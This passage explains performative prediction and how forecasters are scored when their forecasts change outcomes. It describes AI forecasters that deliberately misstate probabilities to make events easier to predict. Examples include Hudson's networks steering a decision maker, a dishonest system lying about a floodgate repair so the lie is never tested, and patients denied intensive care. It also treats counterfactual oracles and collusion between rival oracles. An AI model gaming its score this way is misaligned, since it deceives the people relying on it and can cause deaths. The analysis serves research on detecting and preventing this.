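The problem extends beyond the particular response functions in the examples above. Oesterheld and colleagues consider response functions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves. Under any strictly proper rule that is smooth enough, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also a correct one is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. As in the water example, a tiny misstatement of a correct forecast barely lowers the expected score directly, so honesty is best only if the misstatement also can't raise the score by changing the event's probability. For the Brier score, that requires the response function to be flat at that point or the correct forecast to be exactly 50%, and neither is likely to happen by chance.

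They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. The limit rises with the forecaster's influence and with how fast the rule's rewards grow as events become more predictable. It falls if the rule punishes misstatements more sharply. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, it is

|p − f(p)| ≤ s × |p − 0.5|,

where s is the slope of the response function, meaning how far the chance moves per point of forecast. In the water example, s is 0.2 and the best forecast is 13.3 points from 50%, so the limit is 2.7 points, which is exactly the size of the error. Since no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, the error can never exceed half of s. For the logarithmic score, it can't exceed about 22% of s. A forecaster with an influence of 0.2 could then be wrong by at most 4.5 points, compared with 10 under the Brier score.

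Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors are when an event has five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random response functions, each mixing five random sets of probabilities in proportion to the forecast. A computer then searched for the best-scoring forecast under a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The search finished in time for 948 of the functions.

On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 from the probabilities it led to and 0.152 from the correct forecast. These distances combine the errors on all five outcomes, so a distance of 0.100 could mean overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of the runs, the distance from the resulting probabilities was above 0.138. The error correlated somewhat more with how uneven the correct forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).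 This fits the formula above, in which the forecaster gains nothing near an even split.

In these simulations, the probability of each outcome depends entirely on the forecast, which is rarely true of real events. The averages are therefore best read as the errors of a very influential forecaster that knows exactly how people will respond.

### Whether another rule or an audit would help

For yes-or-no questions, a better scoring rule can in theory fix the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to correct as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. Under these rules, the penalty for a misstatement of a given size grows exponentially from one end of the probability scale to the other.

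The penalty for a misstatement has to grow steeply as the forecast probability rises, which makes the rule hard to use. If the forecaster's influence is at most 0.2 and the designer wants errors below one percentage point, a misstatement near 67% must be penalized 28 times as heavily as the same misstatement near 50%. With an influence of 0.5, it must be penalized about 4,000 times as heavily. A company could hardly pay a human forecaster on such a scale, and an AI system trained on it might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that guarantees a limit on these errors has this defect.

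The exponential rule also makes the forecaster strongly prefer some correct forecasts over others. It always favors the one that gives the highest probability to an outcome the designer picks when writing the rule. For the bank, the designer could pick "no run", but someone again has to decide in advance which outcome the forecaster should favor.

With three or more outcomes, even the theoretical fix fails. An agency might ask whether a river will stay below its mark, pass the mark or overflow the barriers. If people respond to the forecast in a way that makes the overall result easier to predict, the forecaster can misstate the relative probabilities of two outcomes and lose little of its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule prevents all such misstatements when the designer knows only how strong the influence can be. Some error is always possible, and it is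 at least proportional to the influence when the influence is small.

Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result without restricting how the forecast affects the event. The forecaster gains by reducing the second part of the penalty, f(p)(1 − f(p)), so one of their solutions is to use scores that estimate only the gap between the forecast and the probability it leads to.

A simple version is possible when two independent events share the same forecast. Suppose a hospital system gives two similar patients a 40% chance of returning. A return counts as 1 and no return as 0, and the score is the product of the two differences between forecast and outcome. It is 0.36 if both patients return, 0.16 if neither does and −0.24 if only one does. The average score is zero if the true chance is 40%, and otherwise it is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance. A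 lower score is better, so the system does best with a correct forecast and can no longer improve its score by making returns rarer. If several forecasts would prove correct, it has no reason to prefer one of them. This could suit a hospital with thousands of patients, but an election or a particular flood happens only once.

Chan examines a different remedy, auditing forecasters and fining those who misreport. Audits are more likely to catch larger misstatements, so the expected fine grows with the square of the misstatement. In the water example, if the expected fine equals the squared misstatement, the best-scoring forecast moves from 36.7% to 38.8%. If the fine is ten times as large, it moves to 39.8%. No finite fine moves it to 40%, because the expected fine for a very small misstatement is negligible.

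Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary instead of rewarding accuracy. If the audit is the only thing that depends on its forecast, the forecaster does best by being honest. Organizations treat many human experts similarly. But an auditor must already know a good deal about the truth to tell how far a forecast was from it, and a false forecast can look as plausible as an honest one. Chan also says it is unclear how to penalize an AI system for failing an audit.

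### Whether training would produce such a forecaster

All of these results describe a forecaster that seeks the best expected score and knows how people will respond. Whether an AI system becomes such a forecaster depends partly on how its developers train it. Training usually changes a model in many small steps, each of which would have lowered its penalty. With the Brier score, a developer can calculate the direction of a step in two ways. If the calculation treats the outcome as given, the slope of the penalty is

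2(p − f(p)).

If it also counts the effect of the forecast on the outcome, the slope is

2(p − f(p)) + s(1 − 2p).

In the water example, the first expression is zero at 40%, the correct forecast, so training stops there. The second is 0.04 at 40%, so training keeps lowering the forecast until it reaches 36.7%.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe learning from performative predictions as a cycle in which developers fit a model, its release changes the data, and they fit it again. If the developers treat the latest outcomes as given each time, a first forecast of 0% leads to an actual chance of 32%. The next forecast is 32%, which leads to 38.4%, and a forecast of 38.4% then leads to 39.7%. The forecasts settle at 40% even if nobody knows the response function.

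Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this type end at or near a correct forecast if the forecaster's influence is not too strong. They find the same for a prediction market in which each trader is small, because a trader who can't move the price gains nothing by trying. When there are several correct forecasts, the starting point and the details of the method determine which one the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, such training could still end at 90% and cause a run. But the score would not steer training toward the run, and developers who knew about the danger could start from a low forecast or avoid the question.

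Developers train language models mostly on existing text, and they train forecasters on questions that have already resolved. The model's output cannot change those outcomes, so this training does not directly reward influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a system could still come to exploit its influence. A model might search through possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score, because its developers designed it to or because it learned to during training. Developers might also use a training method that does not work by small calculated steps. Reinforcement learning is a likely example if the model's forecasts are published during training, because it strengthens whatever answers earned high rewards, including those that earned them by changing the outcome.

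Competition can have the same effect without any such training. Suppose many vendors each serve a different set of towns, and the forecasts have an influence of 0.4, as in the third row of the table. A system that happens to understate risks below 50% will average 0.232 on events for which an honest one averages 0.240. If towns keep renewing the contracts with the best scores, such systems will become more common, even if no developer intended it and no system models its effect on events.

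Hudson's remaining possibility concerns what a model learns from historical data. A model could learn to make its forecast match the world, or it could learn to produce a match by any available means, including influencing events. These habits produce identical forecasts on past questions, because a forecast can't change what has already happened. They can produce different forecasts only after release, when the model can take into account that people will act on its answers. Developers couldn't tell from training or a backtest which habit the model had learned. The first, simpler habit seems more likely, since the model has had no practice at using influence, but that is a guess about how models generalize.

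Hudson also ran an experiment with small neural networks. Each network predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker, who tended to choose the action with the best predicted result. The training took into account how the predictions affected that choice. The networks became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then declined. They had learned to steer the decision maker toward actions with predictable results. The decision maker's gains leveled off early, but kept rising under a form of training that removed the incentive to steer.

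A bad prediction about an action increased these networks' incentive to prevent that action, and when they prevented it, the prediction was never corrected. When Hudson continued training the networks without counting their effect on the choice, they steered it less.

This shows that the incentive can shape a model's behavior when the training is designed to transmit it. It is weak evidence about commercial forecasters, which aren't trained that way. No published experiment appears to test whether language models misstate forecasts to make events easier to predict. A simple test would be to describe the water example to a model, tell it that a newspaper will print its forecast and that its Brier score matters, and check whether it answers 40% or 36.7%. An answer of 36.7% would show that the model can work out the better-scoring forecast and will give it when the situation is spelled out.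 Researchers would still have to test whether it does so unprompted, when it has to guess how its forecast will affect the outcome.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Concern about accurate but harmful forecasters predates today's systems. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" imagines a machine whose makers want it only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarizes how the machine's answers shape events ("if it says stocks will rise, they'll rise") and push the world toward being more predictable.

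The incentive to make events predictable could be stronger for a forecaster that answers many questions than for one that answers only one. Suppose a false forecast adds 0.2 to the penalty on one question about a river, but leads the reservoir operator to adopt a rigid schedule for releasing water. Ten later questions about the river's level, which would have been even bets, now each have an answer that is 90% likely. The expected penalty on each falls from 0.25 to 0.09, which reduces the total by 1.6. A forecaster that seeks the best total score would accept the added penalty on the first question. Hudson gives an extreme example of the concern, noting that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". This would become a practical danger only if a system planned across questions and had far more influence than a flood forecaster has.

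John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a machine can make self-fulfilling forecasts even if it has no information identifying it as the forecaster. The paper replies to a proposal to build a machine without that information, since it could then hardly plan to use its forecasts. Suppose the machine has learned from the news that a certain predictor is nearly always right, but not that it is that predictor. To forecast whether a bank will fail, it drafts an account of the coming week in which the predictor announces a 30% chance and depositors react. If the reaction would make 30% wrong, the account conflicts with what the machine has learned about the predictor, so it revises the announcement and tries again. It stops only when it reaches a fixed point, where the announced chance is still right after depositors react to it.

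Maxwell acknowledged in the comments on the post that this might not happen. A revision that makes one part of the account more plausible may make another part less so, and the search could get stuck. But a self-fulfilling forecast would be among the most plausible accounts, so a good search would tend to find one.

Repeated use could have the same result. If people ask the machine the same question every day, and its data include yesterday's forecast and how people reacted, its answers may drift until they stop changing. The same could happen with two machines that have no knowledge of themselves, if each reads the other's forecasts. This is plausible for today's forecasters, which search the web for evidence and may find one another's published predictions.

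These routes differ from the ones Hudson describes. A machine that follows them reaches a forecast that is correct once people have heard it, but doesn't choose that forecast because the resulting event is easier to predict. That is much better for someone who needs an honest probability, but less comforting for the bank's depositors, since a machine can also reach the 90% forecast by accident. Maxwell suggests asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its predictions, which would remove the announcement's effect from the forecast.

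### What a good record can hide

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that a history of accurate predictions seems to be a reason to rely on a predictor, even when nobody can explain its success. An influential forecaster may have been accurate partly because its predictions changed the events, and its record may show little sign of this.

When a forecaster misstates probabilities to improve its score, its forecasts no longer match how often the events happen. In the water example, shortages follow 39.3% of the forecasts of 36.7%. A tester would need about 2,600 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. If the influence were 0.4, the forecaster would say 20%, shortages would follow 32% of the time, and about 120 forecasts would be enough. A calibration check can therefore expose the largest misstatements, but they would still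 improve the forecaster's Brier score, which most leaderboards use.

A tester who finds the gap will have a harder time correcting for it than for forecaster C's overconfidence, because C's forecasts did not affect the river. If the newspaper prints 39.3% wherever the system forecasts 36.7%, shoppers respond to the new number and the chance rises to 39.9%. The system's developers may also retrain it on the new outcomes, and if the training rewards influence, the system will learn to allow for the correction.

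When a forecaster chooses among forecasts that would each prove correct if published, testers can't detect the choice from its track record. The banks' forecaster earns an equally good record whether it forecasts 10% or 90%. Testers could add thousands of banks without learning that the forecasts had caused most of the runs. To find that out, they would need to know what happens to similar banks when the newspaper prints a different number or prints nothing.

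## Scoring forecasts that nobody acted on

A newspaper has to withhold some of its forecasts to find out whether printing them causes bank runs. Similarly, the flood agency can separate its system's skill from the effects of the reservoir operator's response only if some forecasts never reach anyone who could act on them.

### Sealed forecasts

Sealing a forecast means recording it for later scoring and keeping it from anyone who could act on it. The flood agency's first year worked this way in effect. In a stricter version, each morning the system writes the question, its forecast, the time and its version number to a log that neither the agency's staff nor the vendor can read or edit. When the question resolves, an administrator opens the entry and scores it.

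If the parties don't trust an administrator, the vendor can publish a hash of each forecast. A hash is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the file. After the question resolves, the vendor releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. If the file contained only a percentage, an operator could compute the hashes for all 101 whole percentages and see which one matches, so the vendor adds a long string of random characters to the file before computing the hash.

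A dishonest vendor could still seal two forecasts for every question, 0% and 100%, and open only the one that proved right. The agency can prevent this by fixing the list of questions beforehand, accepting one forecast for each, and giving the worst possible score to any forecast the vendor fails to open.

A sealed forecast can't affect the outcome, so a proper scoring rule again rewards the system for reporting its honest probability. That probability is the chance of the event if nobody sees the forecast, which is often what a decision maker needs. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat patients more intensively when the forecast risk is higher, a forecast of 30% might prove correct because it prompts a mild treatment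 that leaves the risk at 30%. The 50% figure would be more useful to a doctor deciding how much treatment the patient needs.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals call this kind of sealed test a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions as the patients arrived. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays.

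A silent trial can also catch ordinary failures before they affect patients. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicted whether a swollen kidney in an infant came from a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier tests to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side on which blocked kidneys occurred, and the image format all differed from the earlier data. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

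Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announces a review that found huge variation in how silent trials are run and no formal guidelines for them. Some trials measured things of no use to clinicians. The leader of the wider project wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

### Withholding forecasts at random

A silent trial normally ends when people start using the system, and its results then go out of date as patients, rivers and models change. An organization can keep collecting forecasts that nobody acts on by having the system forecast every case, then using most of the forecasts and withholding a random share.

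Suppose the hospital in the earlier example discharges 1,000 patients, and its system gives each of them a 30% chance of returning within a month. The hospital picks 100 of them at random, hides their forecasts and gives them its usual care. Nurses telephone the other 900. If 30 of the 100 return, the forecasts were accurate. If 135 of the 900 (15%) return, the calls halved the risk. Because the hospital chose the groups at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to the called patients being healthier to begin with.

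The first two rows of the table below look identical to anyone who sees only the cases where people used the forecast, and so do the last two.

| Forecast | Event rate when used | Event rate when withheld | Error of the forecast before its own effect | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% that a patient returns | 15% | 30% | None | 15 points lower |
| 30% that a patient returns | 15% | 15% | 15 points too high | None |
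| 80% that shops run out of water | 80% | 50% | 30 points too high | 30 points higher |
| 80% that shops run out of water | 80% | 80% | None | None |

The main weakness of the method is the small size of the withheld group. With 100 patients and a return rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

so the hospital knows the rate only to within about 9 percentage points either way. The calls might have lowered the return rate by as little as 6 points or as much as 24. To halve the margin, the hospital would have to withhold 400 forecasts, at a cost of about 60 avoidable returns instead of 15. If the forecasts varied and the hospital wanted to check ten probability levels separately, it would have only about ten withheld patients at each level, and a margin of roughly 28 points for those given 30%.

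Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend withholding scores so that developers can retrain a model safely. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but has a slight risk of its own, so doctors prescribe it mainly to women with high scores. If developers retrained the score on those women's records, it would underestimate the danger of their symptoms, because many of them took aspirin. The paper proposes retraining it only on a random group of women for whom nobody calculated a score. It advises against using women who had high scores but went untreated instead, because their doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

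The size of the withheld group involves a tradeoff. If N is the number of patients, n the number withheld, k₁ the average cost of a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost of a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n cases, then

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and withholds the scores of n of them. Each patient costs $1,000 without a score and $600 + $40,000/n with one. Withholding 100 scores gives a model too poor to save anything, and the total is $10 million. Withholding 5,000 gives an excellent model, but too few patients benefit from it, and the total is $8.04 million. The total is lowest, at $6.76 million, when the hospital withholds 1,000 scores. With 40,000 patients, the best number would be 2,000, so a larger hospital can withhold a smaller share.

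Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that if a hospital never updates its model, or retrains it on patients whom the model has affected, the avoidable loss grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. With a well-chosen withheld group and update schedule, the loss need only grow about fourfold when the number of patients grows eightfold. The proof assumes that risks change gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better care, and a hospital would have to check these assumptions.

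### Warnings too useful to withhold

Random withholding could be disastrous for the flood agency. When the forecast is 80%, the reservoir operator's response cuts the chance of a flood to 24%, so withholding ten such forecasts from the operator would cause between five and six extra floods on average. No agency could justify that to get a better estimate.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that withholding a medical score looks "ethically tenuous". They argue that the harm falls on a limited group who still receive ordinary care, whereas everyone gets worse advice from a model that nobody can update properly. This argument is persuasive when ordinary care is good and the outcome is mild, as with tooth decay, one of their examples. They accept that it fails where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable. Withholding is also easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether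 acting on the forecast helps.

An agency can reduce the harm from withholding forecasts by doing so only for low-stakes decisions, such as whether to put a crew on standby. It can also vary the share it withholds by predicted probability, for example withholding 20% of forecasts below 30% and none above 60%, provided it compares used and withheld cases at the same probability level. It would then have no sealed record for the forecasts that lead it to raise barriers.

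Medicine usually tests a system's accuracy separately from its benefit to patients. A silent trial measures accuracy before anyone depends on the system, so no patient loses a warning that others are getting. A randomized trial then tests the whole policy by assigning some patients or hospitals to care with the system and others to care without it, and comparing patient outcomes. *AI as an intervention* recommends judging medical AI by these outcomes, but notes that randomized trials are expensive. If the hospitals assigned to care without the system still run it silently, the same trial can measure both accuracy and benefit.

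Few developers test their systems this thoroughly. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that US regulators had authorized by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time.

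Even a silent trial can put staff in a difficult position if the system detects a danger they have missed. The agency could appoint an outsider to read the sealed forecasts and disclose any with a probability above 95%. Those forecasts would no longer count as sealed, but the record for lower probabilities would remain valid.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Random withholding lets an agency measure a system's influence, but the system still has a reason to use that influence if it is also scored on the forecasts people use. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes that reason. In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that acts only by answering questions. After their counterfactual oracle gives its answer, a random event occurs with some small probability, say 1%. If the event occurs, nobody ever reads the answer, and an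 automated program waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the system's task ends with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that.

Let e be the probability of erasure, p the forecast, and q the chance of the event when nobody reads the forecast. The expected Brier penalty is

e × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

The forecast can't change e or q, so the system does best by reporting q. In the bottled-water example, if the chance of a shortage is 40% when the newspaper prints nothing, the counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 40%, not 36.7%.

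The system also has no reason to set off a bank run. Suppose a bank has a 12% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The system answers 12%, and under the earlier response function, printing that forecast lowers the chance to about 11%. But an honest answer can still do harm under this design. If depositors were already nervous and the chance was 70%, the system would answer 70%, and printing that forecast would raise the chance to about 72%.

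The system also cannot save its best work for the test. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that restates the idea for machine learning, stresses that the random draw of questions to score comes after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't treat scored questions differently from the rest, which a separate test beforehand can't guarantee.

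Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. When investors saw it, a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. They trained the network only on predictions that nobody saw, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published predictions. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the trained network predicted 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8, so the forecast was too low for investors who wanted to know the actual profit. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

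The design is also slow. With a 1% chance of erasure, 1,000 questions produce about ten scores. The flood agency needed 1,760 questions to detect a difference of 0.01 between two systems. With this design, it would need 176,000. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a single erasure can cover many questions, which helps if the outcomes are not closely related.

People must also not ask again when an answer is erased. If they ask a second system and read its reply, the first system is scored on what happened after people did receive a forecast. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect this to happen in practice, because users want answers and may rephrase the question or split it into parts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users then lose no real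 answers, but they also have no real erased cases in which to check the system's forecasts.

The theory also assumes that the system cannot tamper with the scoring program and that training produces a system that seeks the intended reward. The forum post criticizes Armstrong and O'Rourke for calling the design safe without solving such problems. A flood agency faces less risk of tampering and could apply the main idea through a contract that pays the vendor only for accuracy on forecasts that nobody read.

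### Asking about a world without the forecaster

It would be easier to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This is fairly simple for the flood agency, because the system can estimate the river's level assuming the operator hears nothing, and the agency can check such estimates whenever it does withhold a forecast.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers the same request for much more powerful language models, which users would steer by describing the world they want predicted. People rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model told that they had might infer that something strange had happened, such as a hostile AI taking control. Its predictions would then describe that strange world. The paper suggests that people publicly commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask the model to assume that number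 came up. This makes the assumption less strange, though the model might still infer that someone had rigged the generator.

Removing one forecaster may not be enough if others remain, so the paper concludes that users would probably have to ask about a world with no powerful AI at all. But Rubi and Johannes argue that if the imagined world merely lacks this forecaster, people there have a reason to build another. If nobody there can build one, the world may be too different from ours to be useful. Research done there might still be valuable, but advice on managing AI would not be. They suggest replacing the forecaster with a simple one that gives fixed probabilities. The newspaper could ask how depositors would react if it printed last year's average rate of bank runs.

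Most of these questions can't produce a track record, though the forecasts may be useful. A forecast for a world without AI never resolves, but the newspaper could test the version with fixed probabilities by actually printing the average in some cases.

### How influence can return

Sealing a forecast doesn't help much if people see a similar one elsewhere. Suppose two newspapers use copies of the same model, and both copies give each of many banks a 90% chance of a run. One newspaper seals its forecasts and the other prints them. Depositors panic, and nine in ten of the banks suffer a run. The sealed forecasts then look well calibrated, although the printed ones caused the panic.

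Rubi and Johannes describe how this could happen to two counterfactual oracles built by rival laboratories. Each predicts what would happen if people read its rival's answer but not its own. In the bank example, if one system's forecast is 70%, the other's should be 71.8%, and their forecasts climb toward 90%, as the newspaper's daily updates did. Each forecast is accurate given the other, and neither is rewarded for influencing depositors, but together the two systems reach a self-fulfilling forecast.

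The laboratories could avoid this by using the same random draw to choose which answers to erase. If each erases 1% of its answers independently, both erase the answer to the same question only once in 10,000 questions, compared with once in 100 if they share a draw. A vendor could arrange this fairly easily among its own clients, but competitors would have to cooperate, and public forecasts from people and markets would remain.

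People may also guess what a sealed forecast contains. After a year of reading the system's forecasts, the reservoir operator may know that it usually gives 80% when heavy rain falls on wet ground, and act on that number when no forecast arrives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recognize the same risk with doctors who learn how a score works, and suggest having separate staff handle the cases with and without scores. The operator may also take a missing forecast to mean that the river is safe. The agency should therefore explain that it withholds forecasts at random, so a missing forecast is not evidence about the risk.

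Random withholding helps little when there are only a few large events. If a newspaper gave each national election forecast a 10% chance of being withheld, there would be a 35% chance that it withheld none over ten elections. It could seal all its election forecasts, but then readers would get none of them.

For such events, a coarser question may help. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. Suppose three rivers have flood chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a published warning changes them to 45%, 25% and 10%. The first river is still the most likely to flood. An agency can therefore score its answer to "which river is most likely to flood?" without sealing it, if it is confident that the warning won't change the order.

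### When people start following the forecasts

A good sealed record does not show how well forecasts will score once people act on them. When the reservoir operator acts on the flood system's 80% forecasts, the expected score of those forecasts worsens from 0.16 to about 0.50 because the operator's response prevents floods.

The sealed record also can't show whether people will respond sensibly. The operator might release water too late, or release so much that another town floods. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that accurate medical models can lead doctors to make harmful decisions. The agency should therefore use sealed forecasts to judge the system's accuracy, and count floods and damage to judge the results of relying on it.

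### Short horizons as a partial substitute

When an agency can't seal a forecast, it can score predictions of events that will happen too soon for anyone to change, as the Covid-19 forecasters cited by Boeken and colleagues did. Most people who will appear in next week's case count have already caught the virus, so a rule announced today can hardly affect that count. The right horizon depends on how quickly people can respond. If water released from the reservoir takes 12 hours to affect the river at the town, a six-hour forecast of the river's level there is safe to publish and score, but a week-long one isn't.

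Unlike random withholding, short-horizon scoring uses every forecast and deprives nobody of a warning. It fails if people have already reacted to an earlier forecast, though the new forecast can account for reactions that are already visible. Its main limitation is that a system that forecasts well six hours ahead may not do so a week ahead, when it has to predict rain that hasn't fallen yet.

Arun's chain of monthly forecasts does not avoid this problem, since people may react to one published forecast before the next is made. Arun says the problem could become much harder if the AI also takes other actions between forecasts. The flood agency could score all of its six-hour forecasts and seal a few week-long ones for rivers with no reservoir or town nearby, where nobody would have used the warning. It would still have to judge whether those rivers resemble the ones it protects.

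## Asking what would happen under each decision

If the flood agency raises barriers whenever the forecast exceeds 60%, no single forecast of a flood in the town can be right. A sealed forecast could be scored, but the town would get no warning. The agency can instead ask how likely a flood is if the crews raise the barriers and how likely it is if they don't. In the earlier example, the answers are 10% and 80%, and both are still correct after everyone has read them.

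A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if someone takes a stated action or a stated condition holds. Climate scientists already make such forecasts when they project global temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution.

### When a correct answer exists

In the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, every forecast that gives a single figure is wrong because it determines whether policymakers order social distancing. A conditional forecaster can say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. The policymakers compare the two figures and order distancing, and few people fall ill. The forecast influences their decision without changing the effect of distancing.

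Boeken and colleagues prove that asking for a forecast under each action works whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken. The chance of the outcome under each action then doesn't depend on the forecast, so there is exactly one correct answer. They also prove that a correct conditional forecast may not exist if the forecast might affect the outcome in some other way and nothing more is known about how.

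Forecasts can also affect events other than through the agency's decision, which is easy to overlook. Suppose residents read the forecasts too, and stack sandbags when the predicted chance of a flood without barriers is high. The actual chance of a flood without barriers then depends on the forecast again, so the agency has to specify what the residents do as well. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks which restaurant they would enjoy most, but not which dish. A prediction that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap.

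Describing the options in more detail closes such gaps but can produce a very long list. Hudson shows that a user can search the list by repeatedly splitting it in half, asking for forecasts about each half and discarding the worse one. Searching 1,000 options takes about ten comparisons. The search relies on Hudson's method of scoring forecasters against each other, described below, to keep the answers honest.

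### The lie that nobody tests

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a different one may score better. Ordinary proper scoring fails when a forecaster can make events easier to predict, and a conditional forecaster can do this by influencing which action people take.

Suppose the agency has many leaking floodgates and two ways to repair them. Repair A works 55% of the time and repair B works 5% of the time. For each gate, the agency asks the system how likely each repair is to work, then makes the repair with the higher forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analyzed this kind of case in 2010.

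If the system reports honestly, the agency chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If the system falsely reports that A works only 1% of the time, the agency chooses B, and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false report improves the score by 0.2, and it goes undetected because the agency never tries A.

| | Honest system | Dishonest system |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 55% | 1% |
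| Forecast for B | 5% | 5% |
| Repair the agency chooses | A | B |
| Gates fixed, out of 100 | 55 | 5 |
| Calibration error on scored forecasts | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.2475 | 0.0475 |

The dishonest system's scored forecasts are all correct. Its false forecast is about an action the agency never took, so it is never scored.

Lying improves the system's score only if the best option is harder to predict than a worse one. If A worked 97% of the time, an honest system would score 0.0291, and steering the agency toward B would not improve that score. The danger is greatest when people must choose between a promising but uncertain option and a near-certain failure.

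Hudson describes a hospital where this could lead to deaths. Its intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, which is just too low for the patient to get extra care. Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't help. Honest forecasts would lead the hospital to give the care, and the expected penalty would be 0.16. If the system falsely predicted that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital would withhold it. The expected penalty would then be only 0.09, because nine in ten of these patients would die, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

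Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule can't solve this problem if the user always takes the action with the best forecast and the rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which the user prefers. Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that if people may respond to the forecasts in any way, ordinary scoring can reward a false forecast even for the action they take.

### Trying every option now and then

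Economists found the same problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on what will happen under each option. The user takes the option with the best price and cancels the bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. One trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. Traders earn money by improving the price of the developer who is hired. If this trader is honest, the manager hires B, whose price was already right, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader corrects A's price to 70% but pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the trader is paid for the correction. The trader therefore profits from steering the manager toward the developer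 they know more about, even if that developer's result is no easier to predict.

The paper's solution is for the user to choose every option with some probability and to divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the agency carries out the repair with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It divides the penalty by 0.95 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. If the system is honest, its expected penalty is

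0.95 × (A's penalty / 0.95) + 0.05 × (B's penalty / 0.05)

= A's penalty + B's penalty.

The probabilities cancel, so the system can't gain by changing which repair the agency is likely to choose. The expected total is 0.295 for an honest system and 0.587 for one that gives A a 1% chance of working. The second total is higher because the agency now sometimes tries A and finds that it works.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the user to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each student's test. If students know which questions the assistant tends to grade, they will neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant must be willing to grade any question and give more weight to the ones rarely graded.

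Both papers prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that nobody will try, they expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can reward each of them for reporting their own belief.

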